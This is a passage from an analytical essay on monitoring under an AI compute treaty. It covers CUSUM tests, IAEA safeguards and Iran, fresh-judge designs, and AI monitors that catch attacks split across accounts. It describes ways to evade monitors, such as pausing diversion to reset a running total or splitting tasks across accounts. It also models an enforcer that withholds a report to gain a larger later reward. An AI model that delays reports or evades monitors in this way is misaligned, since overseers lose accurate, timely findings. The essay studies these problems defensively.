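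The lasting gap equals the monthly growth divided by the fraction by which the baseline moves each month, so a slower baseline widens the gap. At one percent a month, the gap would settle at 500 chips, well over the alarm line, but an owner who knew this could add only one chip a month and reduce the gap to 100.

A drifting target does the same damage to the CUSUM. If the inspector moves the expected shortfall 10 percent of the way toward each new reading, it gradually absorbs a steady diversion of 50 chips. The diversion raises the reading above the expected shortfall by 50 chips in the first month, 45 in the second and less than the allowance of 25 by the eighth. In total, it adds about 86 chips to a running number that has to reach 859.

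This matters for AI enforcers because learning from recent data is a natural way to build an anomaly detector. An enforcer that kept updating its baseline would carry more information from month to month than one with a fixed baseline, but it would catch fewer slow violations.

The number in a fixed reference can change, since companies legitimately buy and scrap chips, but the rule for changing it has to stay fixed. The declared figure should go up or down only when a document shows chips arriving or leaving, and never because the last count came out different.

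### How nuclear inspectors do it

Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that civilian plants don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. For each part of a plant, the operator takes an inventory at regular intervals and calculates the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

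The first three terms make up the *book inventory*, the amount of material that should be there. If a plant handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs explaining. MUF is almost never zero at plants that handle powders and liquids, because of measurement error. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and one percent for plutonium reprocessing. It also lists "diversion into MUF", hiding a theft within that error, as a known method of concealment.

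The ending inventory of one period is the starting inventory of the next. Each balance therefore begins with whatever is actually in the plant, and a loss in the first year leaves no mark on the second year's balance. To catch a loss spread over several years, inspectors add the balances together to get the *cumulative MUF*. When they do, all the inventories in between cancel out:

cumulative MUF = first inventory + all additions − all removals − latest inventory

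So the inspectors don't need to keep the intermediate inventories to calculate the total. One running number is enough here too.

Adding up many years of records doesn't make up for coarse measurement, though. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A plant that reprocesses 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year would have an annual error of 80 kilograms if its measurements were off by one percent. If someone stole 8 kilograms every year, the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of years, while the accumulated error, assuming it was independent from year to year, would grow with the square root of that number. It would take about 950 years for the loss to stand out as clearly as a 309-chip shortfall. The IAEA supplements accountancy with seals and cameras.

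The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, the removal of a significant quantity at once, from *protracted diversion*, its removal in small amounts over a material balance period (the time between two inventories). Its inspection goal for a plant has a component for each. The quantity component covers the inspections needed to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole balance period. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks needed to rule out an abrupt diversion during the year.

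The deadline for a timely check depends on how long a thief would need to turn the material into bomb components, not on the statistics. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

A chip treaty would need the same kind of deadline, and the CUSUM might well miss it. If the company puts its 50 diverted chips to work each month as they arrive, and loses no performance by running them in scattered places, it finishes a banned run of 700,000 chip-hours in the sixth month. The CUSUM raises the alarm around month 31. A stock count accurate to 100 chips would raise it at about the time the run ended, so in this example a more accurate count would help the inspector far more than a better memory.

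### The smallest possible memory

Ten bits is not the minimum. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an observer who has to decide which of two hypotheses is true and whose memory has only m possible states. After each observation the observer moves to a new state by a fixed rule and keeps nothing else. Hellman and Cover worked out the lowest long-run probability of error that any such rule can approach. When the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, it is

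error = 1 ÷ (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

γ (not the discount factor here) measures how informative the most telling observations are. It is the largest likelihood ratio that any observation gives between the two hypotheses, divided by the smallest. These two ratios come from the observations that most favour each hypothesis.

Suppose the inspector records only whether each month's count came out short. An honest company comes out short in half of all months, and a company that diverts 50 chips does so in about 69 percent of them. A short month is 1.38 times as likely under diversion, and a month that isn't short is 0.62 times as likely, so γ is about 2.24. With two memory states, the inspector is wrong 40 percent of the time. The error rate falls to under 6 percent with eight states (three bits), about 0.2 percent with 16, and about four in a million with 32.

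*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes the machine that achieves this. Its states form a row, and it moves one step up after a short month and one step down otherwise. It leaves either end only if the next observation points the other way and a random coin, heavily weighted toward tails, comes up heads. The coin keeps the machine at the ends longer, where it is least likely to be wrong.

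The drawback is that low error can take a long time to reach. Hellman and Cover's formula describes the error after an unlimited number of observations, and the closer the machine comes to the minimum error, the more rarely it leaves an end state. An enforcer with five bits might almost never be wrong in the long run and still take decades to detect that a company had started cheating. Berg and colleagues say they know of no interesting problem for which anyone has worked out the complete trade-off between memory and number of observations.

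Berg and colleagues report that for any given number of states, there are problems on which some machine with a random coin is almost always right, while every machine without one does hardly better than guessing. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any particular problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the missing coin, however large the memory already is.

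The result changes if the rule may depend on the date, because three states are then enough to push the error as close to zero as one likes. Berg and colleagues set aside machines with such a clock, because the clock is memory that the number of states doesn't include. The same caution applies to an enforcer whose instructions include the date, or the fact that this is the company's fortieth inspection, since it then has information about the past that it didn't have to store.

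Hellman and Cover assumed that every observation came from the same source, but a company trying to avoid detection would not meet that assumption. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary see all past observations and machine states before choosing, within limits, how likely each value of the next observation is. The error still falls exponentially with the number of states. They built a machine that needs at most one more state than the best possible machine. So a detector this small can work even if the company learns what is in its memory.

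Their guarantee covers a company that varies how much it diverts but always stays within the range that counts as diversion. It doesn't cover a company that stops for a while. Under the CUSUM, a company that could see the running number might take 200 chips in one month, which raises the number by 175, and then take nothing for seven months while the allowance brings it back to zero. The company would average 25 chips a month, and by pausing whenever the number got high, it could continue for far longer than the table suggests. The reset at zero, which prevents old luck from hiding a new diversion, also erases the evidence of earlier diversions. A stock count against a fixed figure avoids this problem because a pause doesn't bring the chips back.

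### Rules that a monitor can enforce

To check some rules, a monitor needs no statistics, only a record of what has already happened. Computer scientists have studied how much of that record it needs. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed programs that watch another program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. It described these monitors as *security automata*, which consist of a set of states and the allowed moves between them. If no move is allowed, the monitor stops the program.

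One of his examples is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. It needs one bit of memory, however long the program runs.

Schneider proved that such monitors can only enforce *safety properties*, rules that a particular bad thing never happens. A program breaks such a rule at a definite moment and can't undo the breach afterwards. "No site may run more than 16 unregistered H100s" is a safety property. "Every site must eventually let inspectors in" isn't, because at any moment the site could still let them in later. Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by halting activity just before the violation, because the deadline will pass anyway.

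By definition, these monitors use only the steps the program has taken so far, so any rule they can enforce can be enforced without knowing what the program will do next.

A monitor's record can in principle grow without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store an ever larger total. A cap needs only a fixed amount of memory, because the monitor can stop counting once the total reaches the cap. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a model, a monitor would need 80 bits if it counted every operation and 20 if it counted chip-hours. Schneider observed in 2000 that the security rules people actually used needed only modest storage, and he saw no reason to expect specialised ones to be different. He was writing about computer security, but a cap on training compute also seems to need little storage,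 provided the monitor can recognise a model after its developer has renamed or sold it.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it remembers which events have happened but not their order. This *shallow history* is enough to enforce several rules in common use. One of them, the Chinese Wall policy, bars a consultant who has seen one company's confidential files from seeing a competitor's. To enforce it, the monitor only needs to remember which files the consultant has opened.

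A monitor that records only the set of past events can't enforce every rule. Fong considers a rule that allows four events in the order a, b, c, d or b, a, d, c, and in no other. After a and b have happened, whether c or d may follow depends on which came first, and the set {a, b} doesn't record their order. Fong arranges monitors by how much they record, from no memory to the complete history, and proves that recording strictly more always makes more rules enforceable. Tawbi, Debbabi and Talhi (2008) continued this work in *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints*, using monitors whose history has a fixed bound.

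A shallow history misses slow diversion. If the event is "a chip left the site without papers", repeat occurrences add nothing to the set. But Fong points out that what a shallow history can detect depends on how one describes the events. If each event includes its time, a shallow history contains everything that the complete one does. Serial numbers would have a similar effect. A set of missing serial numbers also gives a count of missing chips, so a registry that looked like a plain list could support a rule about totals.

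Fong shows that forgetting can also help, because a monitor that erases certain events by a fixed rule can enforce some policies that it could not if it kept them all. For example, when a file may go through the same procedures more than once, the monitor needs to know which procedure came last, and older entries make that harder to tell.

Enforcing a treaty is harder than monitoring software in some respects. Schneider assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the program at any moment, and keeps its state where the program can't alter it. An operating system can meet all three conditions, but an inspector who visits a warehouse once a month sees few of the steps and usually can't prevent any of them.

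### State without goals

The CUSUM, Hellman and Cover's machine and the security automata all carry information from one episode to the next, but none of them has a goal. The CUSUM's update rule computes a new running number from the old one and the latest reading. It has no preference about next month's reading and no way to influence it. A running number of 850 means an alarm is probably close, but the test does nothing to bring it about or delay it.

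The CUSUM is a simpler counterexample than BoMAI to the idea that anything with a memory will plan across episodes, and unlike BoMAI it needs little enough computation to be usable. An ordinary spreadsheet could hold the running numbers for 10,000 companies in about 12 kilobytes. The CUSUM is also a more limited counterexample, because it doesn't plan at all, while BoMAI plans within its episode. An AI enforcer that reads "850" at the start of an inspection may understand what the number means, and what it does with that knowledge depends on its objective.

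The running number would help with a capable enforcer because anyone with the monthly counts can recalculate it, so the enforcer has no choice about what to write down. The CUSUM's update rule can't produce a note such as "keep the manager of Site 14 friendly until March." An enforcer could use the number to send its successor a message only by falsifying a count, which a second counter could expose.

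### When nobody knows what to look for

Everything so far assumes that someone has described the violation in advance. The CUSUM needs a quantity to add up and a shift size to detect, Hellman and Cover's machine needs two hypotheses, and a security automaton needs a rule. If the pattern is unknown, the memory requirement can be very different.

Berg and colleagues describe an extreme case, which Ran Raz analysed. An observer has to find a secret string of d bits. Each observation gives a random selection of positions in the string and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. An observer who stores about d observations, which takes about d² bits, can find the string by solving them as a system of equations. Raz proved that an observer with fewer than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) observations. For a string of 1,000 bits, which itself fits into 125 bytes,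 roughly a thousand observations and 125 kilobytes of memory are enough, but an observer with less than 5 kilobytes needs at least a trillion observations.

Raz's problem is a worst case, and smugglers don't hide chips by odd and even numbers. But he later showed that a large class of learning problems have the same sharp threshold, and a milder version with chips is easy to construct. Suppose an inspector oversees 1,000 companies, and 20 of them have secretly agreed to divert 5 chips a month each. The CUSUM for any one of the 20 takes about 46 years on average to raise the alarm. If the inspector knew which 20 to combine, a CUSUM tuned to their total would take about eight years. But there are more than 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20, so the inspector can't keep a running number for each. The inspector has to keep the individual readings and wait for a clue, such as a shared address or shipping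 agent, that suggests which companies belong together.

C4ADS found the smuggled chips in much this way. Running totals would have helped little, because no one knew beforehand what to total. Totals also don't keep the individual readings, so if inspectors learn in 2030 of a trick that companies have used since 2027, they will need an archive to search the past three years for it.

Some mixed evidence can be combined into a running total. Bourazas gives a general form of the CUSUM that adds, for each observation, the logarithm of how many times likelier it is with a violation than without one. An odd power bill that is twice as likely at a site with a covert project adds 0.69, and so does an equally suspicious resignation. Ten such clues, if independent, would multiply the odds of a violation by about a thousand. But someone has to assign a number to each clue, and the total loses the connections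 between them. If the technician who resigned also signed for a missing crate, the two events together are much stronger evidence than the sum of their scores, and only an enforcer that can look up both names would notice.

The archive doesn't need to be large, because eight years of monthly readings from 1,000 companies take up about as much space as a photograph. But finding a pattern nobody has described requires a capable reader with access to many years of evidence at once, and such a reader is much harder to keep simple than a running number.

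## Keeping the record outside the enforcer

An AI can use many years of evidence without remembering any of it if someone else keeps the evidence. In a *fresh-judge design*, the operators start a new copy of the enforcer for each decision. The copy reads a record that others have written and gives a ruling, and then the operators delete the copy.

As worded, the argument that memory leads to planning across episodes doesn't apply to a fresh judge, because it carries nothing between episodes. But the design has its own problems, most of which concern the record.

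### From observation to ruling

For the company that receives 10,000 AI chips a month and may be diverting 50 of them, the supplier reports how many chips it shipped, and a counter at the loading dock records how many arrived. Inside a data centre, the observers could be machines. Baker and colleagues describe taps that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, and chip features that log traces of activity. None of these devices has to be intelligent. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around most of them until researchers solve a list of open problems.

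A registry then records each observation as a dated entry in a fixed format and updates any running totals by a published rule. The enforcer takes no part in this. If an AI inspector does the counting, its form should have room for a number and little else.

Nobody should be able to change an old entry. When a count turns out to be wrong, the registry adds a correction and leaves the original in place. A common way to enforce this is for each entry to include a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A dishonest registry could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, so several governments would each keep a copy of the latest hash to compare with the registry's.

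The fresh copy of the enforcer receives the rule, the company's entries, the running total and the latest reading. It returns one ruling from a short list, such as "no finding", "investigate" or "not enough evidence", and cites the entries it relied on. Someone else acts on the ruling. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, because verification can concentrate information and power.

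The ruling probably has to go into the record too, which lets the enforcer pass a little information to later copies of itself. A choice among three rulings carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Citing three of 96 entries carries up to about 17 bits, because there are 142,880 possible combinations. A page of free-form reasoning carries thousands of bits, enough to pass on a goal. The operators could therefore show the reasoning and citations to human reviewers and let later copies see only the ruling.

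*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, similarly suggests that when an AI has long-term memory, a second copy that can't read those memories should watch it. It warns that the second copy may miss bad actions because it lacks the context. A fresh judge has less of this problem because it gets its context from the registry.

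Anyone with the model and the record can also repeat a fresh judge's decision. Two rival governments could each run a copy of the model on the same entries and compare the results. They couldn't do that with an enforcer whose rulings depended on years of its own experience.

### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have worked from an external record for decades. The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field, and in 2021 its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, or roughly 100 each. A seal is a uniquely identifiable fastener that nobody can open without leaving signs. An inspector who finds it intact and matches it with the agency's files can conclude that the container has stayed shut since a colleague sealed it, even if the two have never met.

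Cameras do the same job for rooms, and the operator's declarations supply the figures that inspectors check. The IAEA calls the result *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken body of evidence about where material and equipment have been between inspections. Inspectors don't have to remember anything themselves, as long as the record has no gaps.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extra monitoring. The monitoring covered workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying it altogether.

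The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the compromise that Iran and the agency then reached. The cameras kept running and the agency serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seals. The agency could view the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal.

This arrangement protected the recordings from secret changes but not from loss. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA installed new cameras there in December, but it couldn't be sure the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime. A year after the incident, Iran told the agency to remove all 27 of its extra cameras and two other monitoring devices. The IAEA estimated it could tolerate a break in monitoring of three to four weeks at most. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head,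 warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and divert them to unknown locations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

The cameras didn't return. After twelve weeks, the IAEA judged that it would find it hard to confirm that Iran's declared stock of centrifuges and heavy water was consistent with the situation before February 2021, even if Iran handed over every record and the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Three years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency would never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

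The inventory equation shows why. The number of centrifuges that should exist is the starting number, plus those built, minus those scrapped. Inspectors can count the machines they are shown, and Iran's declared plants had more than 20,000 installed in early June 2025. But that count would be the same whether the workshops had built 500 spare machines or 5,000. Only the cameras could have provided an independent record of how many were built, since any figure Iran provided later would come from the party under inspection. Inspectors might still find hidden centrifuges, since these leave traces that can be detected now, but they wouldn't know how many to look for.

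The IAEA kept track of Iran's uranium for longer. Then, on 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, is 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. This includes 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

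The IAEA told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency can't provide information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stockpile.

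Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed it to do so (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

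The gap in the uranium record may be easier to repair than the one in the centrifuge record, because the agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of the most enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure uranium again. If they found nearly all of it, they could be fairly confident that little had gone missing. If they found 400 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or in another building. They would also need to know whether Iran had enriched any more in the meantime.

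For an AI treaty, the easiest of these problems to fix is where the copies are kept. A seal reveals tampering, but it doesn't help inspectors if the building's owner refuses to let them in. A registry that keeps a copy in another country can read it without the inspected state's permission.

The rules also have to specify how to treat a missing entry. Suppose the company with 10,000 chips a month blocks the count, and the registry enters a shortfall of zero. The running number in the CUSUM test then falls by 25 chips for each month without a count, so the company can erase earlier evidence by blocking counts. If the registry instead enters the largest shortfall it would normally tolerate, 309 chips, the running number rises by 284 a month and sets off the alarm in the fourth month at the latest. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, as it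 does in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make it a violation in itself. But counters can break and a war can stop inspections without any cheating, so an alarm of this kind should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

### Summaries of summaries

One copy of an AI can read a whole registry of chip counts, but other records are far too long for that. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it began letting its Claude models operate computers for customers. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling them apart requires looking at many requests.

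In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first summarises each interaction separately, reducing as many as several hundred thousand tokens to a few hundred. Each summary follows a set structure that covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then summarise them together, usually for one user at a time. This second summary breaks down the kinds of use, rates the possible harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer at Anthropic who thinks it points to a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

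The system's instructions listed possible harms and also asked it to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. A running total couldn't have done this. In ordinary use, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a small amount of advertising spam.

Human raters judged 96 percent of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98 percent complete enough. If omissions are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 summaries leaves out something important is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 98 or so summaries, but the enforcer might miss a violation that depended on one delivery note.

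Unlike a chip registry, this record is partly the work of an AI much like the one that reads it, because a language model decides what goes into each summary. The citations make up for this somewhat by letting a person go back to the original.

### Finding the parts of a split task

Anthropic's system mostly looks at one user at a time, so it could miss a harmful task that someone has split across several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for this case in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). In their tests on cybersecurity tasks, a standard monitor, which reads each conversation separately, caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts.

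Their monitor works in stages:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second program turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of earlier requests that it most resembles. If it resembles none of them, it starts a new group.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries. When their highest scores add up to more than a set limit, or a single request looks suspicious enough, the system calls a language model.
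4. The language model reads the new request alongside the related entries from other accounts and decides whether to block it.

In the last stage, the language model is much like a judge who is new to the case. It reads a file that a fixed procedure has assembled and returns a decision. The system rarely calls the model, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no delay.

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught split attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard one, before the most harmful stages. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The team spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and improving it, and found that it also caught ordinary attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because people reuse the same tricks on different accounts.

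Grouping might also help an inspector find the 20 companies that secretly agree to divert a few chips each, because a program can quickly compare each new entry with the existing groups instead of testing every possible combination. Grouping works on split attacks because the parts of one attack share features. But the 20 companies might share nothing except a shipping agent, and the program could use that only if someone had recorded the agent's name.

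### Records that expire

A registry that deletes its entries too soon can't help detect violations that build slowly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That may be reasonable for investigating an accident, but the Act was not written with slow-building violations in mind.

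A CUSUM takes about 31 months to catch the company that diverts 50 chips a month. If the registry keeps readings for only six months, it will have deleted the first 25 months of readings by the time the alarm goes off. The alarm still works because the running total survives, but nobody can recalculate it or check whether the early counts were reported honestly. The problem is worse for a training run that uses 16 H100s for five years. An auditor with six months of logs and no running total would see a tenth of the run.

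Some records also need regular maintenance. The IAEA's remote monitoring equipment in Iran needed new data storage every three months, and the Arms Control Association reported that one deadline for replacing the storage had passed in late August 2021.

The retention period should therefore depend on the slowest violation the treaty is meant to catch, with some extra time for an investigation. Storage is cheap for records as small as monthly chip counts, so privacy and secrecy are better reasons to delete them than cost.

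### Summaries that lose the evidence

If raw logs are too long or too sensitive to keep, an AI could condense them and update the summary as new evidence arrives, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can work very badly.

One experiment used 19 puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, could solve all 19 without any memory. It then went through them again one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated a written list of lessons after each. Using that list, it solved only about 54 percent. When it instead wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, it still solved them all.

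In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied what the model could do to its memory at each update.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy on puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited one | 64.0% |
| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

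Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory and 80 percent when it managed its own notes, but fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more from its notes, rising from 40 to 58 percent, but then dropped to 48 percent. *Always-On Agents* cites related work in which several purpose-built memory systems did worse than just showing an agent its recent history.

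These were lessons for solving puzzles, and nobody seems to have run the same test on inspection records. But some of the causes Zhang and colleagues identify would probably apply there too. Their models grouped cases that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. An inspector's note that a site used three percent too much power during a heatwave could turn into a note that the site uses too much power. A few updates later, the site might be on a list of suspects for reasons nobody could trace.

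The remedy is fairly simple: the registry keeps the original entries, and whenever a judge needs a summary, a fresh copy writes one from the originals and never edits an old one. Anthropic's system is closer to this than to the continuous rewriting that did the damage, since it summarises in only two steps and its second summary links back to the interactions. The drawback is that someone has to keep the originals, which a state with secrets would like to avoid.

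### Writers who lie

Hashes and seals protect an entry only after someone has written it. If the clerk at the loading dock takes a bribe and enters 10,000 chips instead of 9,950, the chain of hashes will preserve the false number.

The best defence is a second record kept by someone with different interests. The supplier knows how many chips it sold, and customs officers in the exporting country know how many left. Trade data already works this way by accident, as the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments shows. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for a similar reason, and three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

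If a cheat had a 10 percent chance of corrupting each of three records, and the chances were independent, it would corrupt all three one time in a thousand. But the chances often won't be independent, because a government has power over every clerk, sensor and company within its borders. Three records kept in one country may therefore be little safer than one.

A language model that writes part of the record can also be a weak point, because the material it reads may contain text meant to mislead it. Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact wording of their summariser's instructions for this reason.

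### States that want inspectors to forget

A record that helps catch cheats may also help spies. In November 2026, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse what the agency knows. Logs kept under an AI treaty would raise the same worry.

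A fresh AI judge has an advantage here over a human inspector, who can't be made to forget a secret. Suppose the AI runs on a sealed computer inside the inspected country. It reads the full logs, returns one of three rulings and is then deleted. Deleting it keeps the enforcer from building up memories and also protects the country's secrets.

Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, and Baker and colleagues say that small computing clusters that rival states can secure together still need to be built. One ruling reveals at most 1.6 bits, but a thousand could reveal as many as 1,600, and the location of a building takes only about 50. An inspecting state that could word the questions freely might learn much that has nothing to do with the treaty, so the treaty should fix both the questions and how often inspectors may ask them.

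Even after the judge is deleted, the logs have to be stored somewhere. The 2021 compromise left them in Iran, and the IAEA lost the use of them. A state could keep its logs at home but give inspectors a hash of them every month. If it later opened the logs, inspectors could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them, but the hashes would be useless if the state refused to open the logs.

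Storing an encrypted copy abroad would be safer, with the key divided among, say, five parties, any three of whom could open it together. The inspected state could then neither destroy the copy nor block access to it, but it would have to trust that no three of the five would ever collude. Many governments might refuse, leaving inspectors to choose between a record they may lose and no record at all.

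### Choosing what to record and when to look

A fresh judge can rule only on what the file contains. Brown and colleagues' monitor can't link requests by a feature nobody measured, and a chip registry without serial numbers can't show that a chip found in a warehouse is the one that went missing in March. Someone has to choose what to record years before anyone knows which details will matter.

Politics limits that choice. The cameras that Iran had removed in 2022 went beyond what its basic agreement with the IAEA required. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had added them, and the cameras stayed only as long as Iran tolerated them. According to the International Crisis Group, Grossi said at the time that nobody could enter a new agreement "without knowing what your baseline is".

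A fresh judge can't decide to come back in six months either, because it won't exist by then, so something outside it has to start each review. A calendar is the simplest trigger, but a cheat can plan around it. An alarm triggered by a running total is harder to plan around and saves effort, but it responds only to quantities that someone chose to add up. Random reviews can catch violations nobody expected, but slowly. If a lottery picks one company in 20 for a full review each month, a given company has a 46 percent chance of at least one review in a year.

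If the enforcer made these choices itself, it would again be writing its own memory, and it would have to consider the future to choose well. An enforcer that cares only about today's case has no reason to install a camera whose recordings will matter in six years. The fresh-judge design lets the enforcer use records of the past without keeping a memory of its own, but people still have to do the long-range planning.

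## When memory gives a short-sighted system reasons to plan ahead

An enforcer that keeps its own notes is cheaper to build than a tamper-proof registry, so some developers will probably build one. The third step of the argument that memory undoes myopia is that such an enforcer will come to plan across episodes. Whether it does depends mostly on how the developers train it. Training favours planning ahead if a reward in one episode can reinforce what the enforcer did or wrote in an earlier one, and keeping notes doesn't by itself make that possible.

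### Two inspections and one violation

Suppose an enforcer finds ten undeclared chips. It can report them now for a reward of 1, or let the violation grow and report it at the next inspection for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 3γ now, so the enforcer reports immediately if γ is zero but does better by waiting once γ exceeds one third.

This assumes the enforcer will find the chips again. Suppose the building has so many rooms that the enforcer has only a one-in-four chance of finding them without a note. If it has written down the room number, it is certain to find them. The table shows the value of waiting, compared with a value of 1 for reporting now.

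| | Later reward doesn't count (γ = 0) | Later reward counts (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 0 | 0.675 |
| A note of the room number | 0 | 2.7 |

Here, the enforcer gains by waiting only if it has the note and values later reward. The note makes the plan workable but gives the enforcer no reason to follow it. But an enforcer that values later reward can do harm even without memory. If the chips were in plain sight, an enforcer with γ at 0.9 would wait without writing anything down.

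Giving a reward of 1 for a violation of any size would fix this example, because the enforcer would never gain by waiting. But the designers would have to foresee every opportunity of this kind, such as overlooking a manager's small offences in return for tips about competitors. Setting γ to zero removes the reason for all such investments at once, including good ones like installing a sensor.

### How a later reward reaches an earlier choice

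*Credit assignment* determines which earlier actions training reinforces for a later result. In a simple policy-gradient method, the developers log each action and the rewards that followed it, and make the action more likely if those rewards were better than average. This works even if the enforcer doesn't think about the future. If it sometimes stays silent by chance, and training credits the silence with the 3 points that arrive a month later, it will stay silent more often.

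Writing a note is also an action. If training never credits a note with later results, it can't favour notes that set up later rewards. But it can't favour useful notes either, so developers who want useful notes have a reason to credit them with later results.

Some training methods already reward a model for how its actions affect later attempts. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on games and simulated web shopping, with up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then reads both before trying again. Training credits earlier actions with the rewards of later attempts, using a cross-episode discount factor of 0.6 by default. It also trains each reflection on the reward of the next attempt. This model beat one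 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on shopping.

This is harmless in a game that restarts from the same position each time, because only the model's memory carries over between attempts, but an enforcer's surroundings don't restart. With a factor of 0.6, a reward of 3 is worth 1.8 after a wait of one inspection and 1.08 after two, so the enforcer would wait in both cases. The method works because it teaches the model to invest in later attempts, which a myopic enforcer is not supposed to do. Developers who adopted it to get better notes could remove the enforcer's myopia without noticing.

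### Control incentives over a note

A system has a *control incentive* over a variable if changing that variable would help it score better on its objective. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed how to find these incentives using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A control incentive over a variable is possible if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts toward its objective.

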